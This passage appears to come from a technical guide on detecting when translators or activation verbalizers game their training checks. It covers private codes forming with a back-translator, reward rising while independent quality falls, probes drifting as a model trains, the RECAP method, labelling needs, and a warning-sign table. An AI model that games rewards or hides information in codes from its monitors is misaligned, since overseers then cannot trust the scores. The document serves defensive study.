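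For a goal translator, the equivalent is a back-translator from another model family that never trains on the translator's output. The builder scores the same translations with both back-translators at intervals during training. If the usual score rises and the independent score doesn't, the translator and its usual back-translator may be developing a code. The builder should keep the independent back-translator out of the reward, since a translator that trains against it can learn its weaknesses. Even then, the two back-translators can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent evidence.

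### Remedies that failed

As a remedy, Dingeto tried rewarding the released NLA's verbalizer for making claims that matter, first by training on the best of several samples and then with GRPO. The reward rose both times, but a separate flip test found no increase in the share of claims that mattered. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. The flip test was useful for measuring the NLA but didn't work as a reward for training it.

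Another remedy is to change the target model, the network whose activations the NLA describes. Dingeto trained this model to make its activations more like their reconstructions, so that descriptions would leave less out. The training removed details from the activations at every strength tested. A reconstruction lacks whatever the description failed to convey, so an activation can come to resemble it by losing the same information. The model still predicted text as well as before, so the loss could not be detected from its ordinary performance.

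A frozen probe became unreliable as a reference when the target model kept training. Its accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still present but arranged differently, and Dingeto restored the probe by fitting a conversion between about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, which required no labels. Anyone who monitors a model with a probe during training needs to recalibrate the probe.

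### Training the target model to be readable

The remedy that worked also trains the target model, but on facts from outside it. Dingeto calls the method RECAP. The builder chooses some facts, attaches simple predictors that try to read them from the activation, and minimizes

loss = text prediction error + *w* × fact prediction error

where *w* sets how much the facts count. The target model thus learns to store the chosen facts where a simple predictor can find them.

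In the invented stories, new probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. New verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared, but text prediction error rose by 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared recently in the text.

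| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe ranks a present word above an absent one | 77–80% | 97–99% |
| Verbalizer's stated words that are correct | 6% | 44% |
| Probe ranks a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |

Prediction error increased by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. An early 512-word version also showed why the final test needs new probes. Its predictors achieved a low error by nearly always answering "absent", and a new probe could read nothing extra from the activations.

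More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still wrong, so the probe was the better source. Dingeto also tested deliberate attempts to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. These attempts removed most of the penalty for a false claim, but the probe still detected most of the false claims on the RECAP model.

The benefit covers only the chosen facts. Most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them on every tenth step preserved most of it. RECAP shows only that a model stores a fact, not that the fact influences what the model does. The method also needs correct labels for the facts during training. For the guarded diamond, those labels would have to come from people who might believe the faked video.

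### Following a labelled set beside the reward

The builder can hold a small set of goals with known translations out of training, use it to measure translation quality directly, and plot that quality beside the reward. The two curves often diverge, though not always in the same way.

| Experiment | Training reward | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers scored against lists of criteria, in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) | Rose to 72% | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined |
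| Legal answers scored on surface features, in *Better Call Reward* (2026) | Rose from −0.5 to +1.7 | Stayed near zero |
| Programs scored by a few tests, in Zhang | Overstated success by 8.4 points | Within 0.2 points of training with stricter tests |

In the medical case, quality and reward improved together at first, so an early check would have been reassuring. By step 600, the model was worse on the independent measure than it had been at step 240. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2023 experiment where a fixed model stood in for human raters. The score it gave the trained model rose and then fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point.

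*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't necessarily produce this curve. If a check gives every translation the same undeserved bonus, the ranking doesn't change, and GRPO subtracts the bonus along with the group mean. The damage comes from errors that favor some wrong outputs over right ones. In Zhang's experiment, the false passes were common from the first steps and did not increase, which may be why they did so little harm. The models were small and the runs short, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

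A builder can get labelled translations by describing formulas in English, using invented worlds like Dingeto's, or practicing on a language that some people can read. All of these may be easier to translate than the goals that matter. The builder should also score several abilities separately, since a single average could hide a decline in one of them, like the declines Bazzani and Mossing saw late in NLA training.

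### How many labels a test needs

In the calculation at the start of this section, the share of accepted translations that were wrong rose from 9.5% to 15.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change with a standard significance test, a builder would need labels for about 470 accepted translations before training and another 470 after.

Measuring the pass rate of wrong translations takes less labelling, because that rate changes far more, from 40% to 70%. About 40 wrong translations at each point are enough. If a fifth of all translations are wrong, experts would find about 40 by labelling 200 random outputs, including ones that the check rejected. Labelling only accepted outputs would save no work and would make this pass rate impossible to calculate.

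Smaller samples can reveal only large changes. *Better Call Reward* used 84 held-out examples, which gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Denamganaï's 96 conversations were enough to show that one judge learned something from Qwen's descriptions, but not that it learned more than the other readers did. Bazzani and Mossing built 62 tasks to test whether an NLA reveals that a model has made something up. They did not use the results to compare versions of the NLA because the results varied too much between training runs.

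Choosing when to stop training may take fewer labels than estimating an error rate. Shafayat and colleagues used a 1% sample, about 170 problems, to decide when to stop. But if the builder uses a labelled set to choose the stopping point, the score on that set will be slightly too favorable at that point, so a fair final estimate requires a second set.

Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. A test that needs 200 labels would then still need at least 100.

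These estimates also treat each translation as separate evidence. Two hundred random goals may include only a few with an exception or a "never", so the builder should add more goals of the kinds where mistakes would be serious.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while accuracy on the labelled set stays level or falls | The translator is learning errors that the check passes | Return to the best earlier version, plant the new errors and repair the check |
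| One kind of planted error passes as often as correct translations do | The check can't detect that difference | Add a test for it, such as a solver comparison or an observed action |
| Correct translations of hard goals fail much more often than those of easy ones | The judge or back-translator can't handle the harder goals | Use a stronger one, or leave those goals out of the reward |
| Flipping an important detail doesn't change the score | The back-translator or comparer ignores it | Read the back-translation, then replace whichever is at fault |
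| Flipping a false detail lowers the score | The pair has a private code | Confirm with an independent reader, then retrain with a frozen back-translator |
| With an independent reader, both true and false details matter less | The new reader may simply be weaker | Try a stronger reader before concluding that there is a code |
| The score stays high with mismatched evidence or after a change of names | The reader is guessing from other cues | Remove the cues and subtract the baseline |
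| Outputs become empty or nearly identical | Training has collapsed | Stop, return to an earlier version and add a reward that compares each output with its source |
| A frozen probe loses accuracy as the target model trains | The model now stores the information differently | Recalibrate the probe, and check with a new one that the information is still there |
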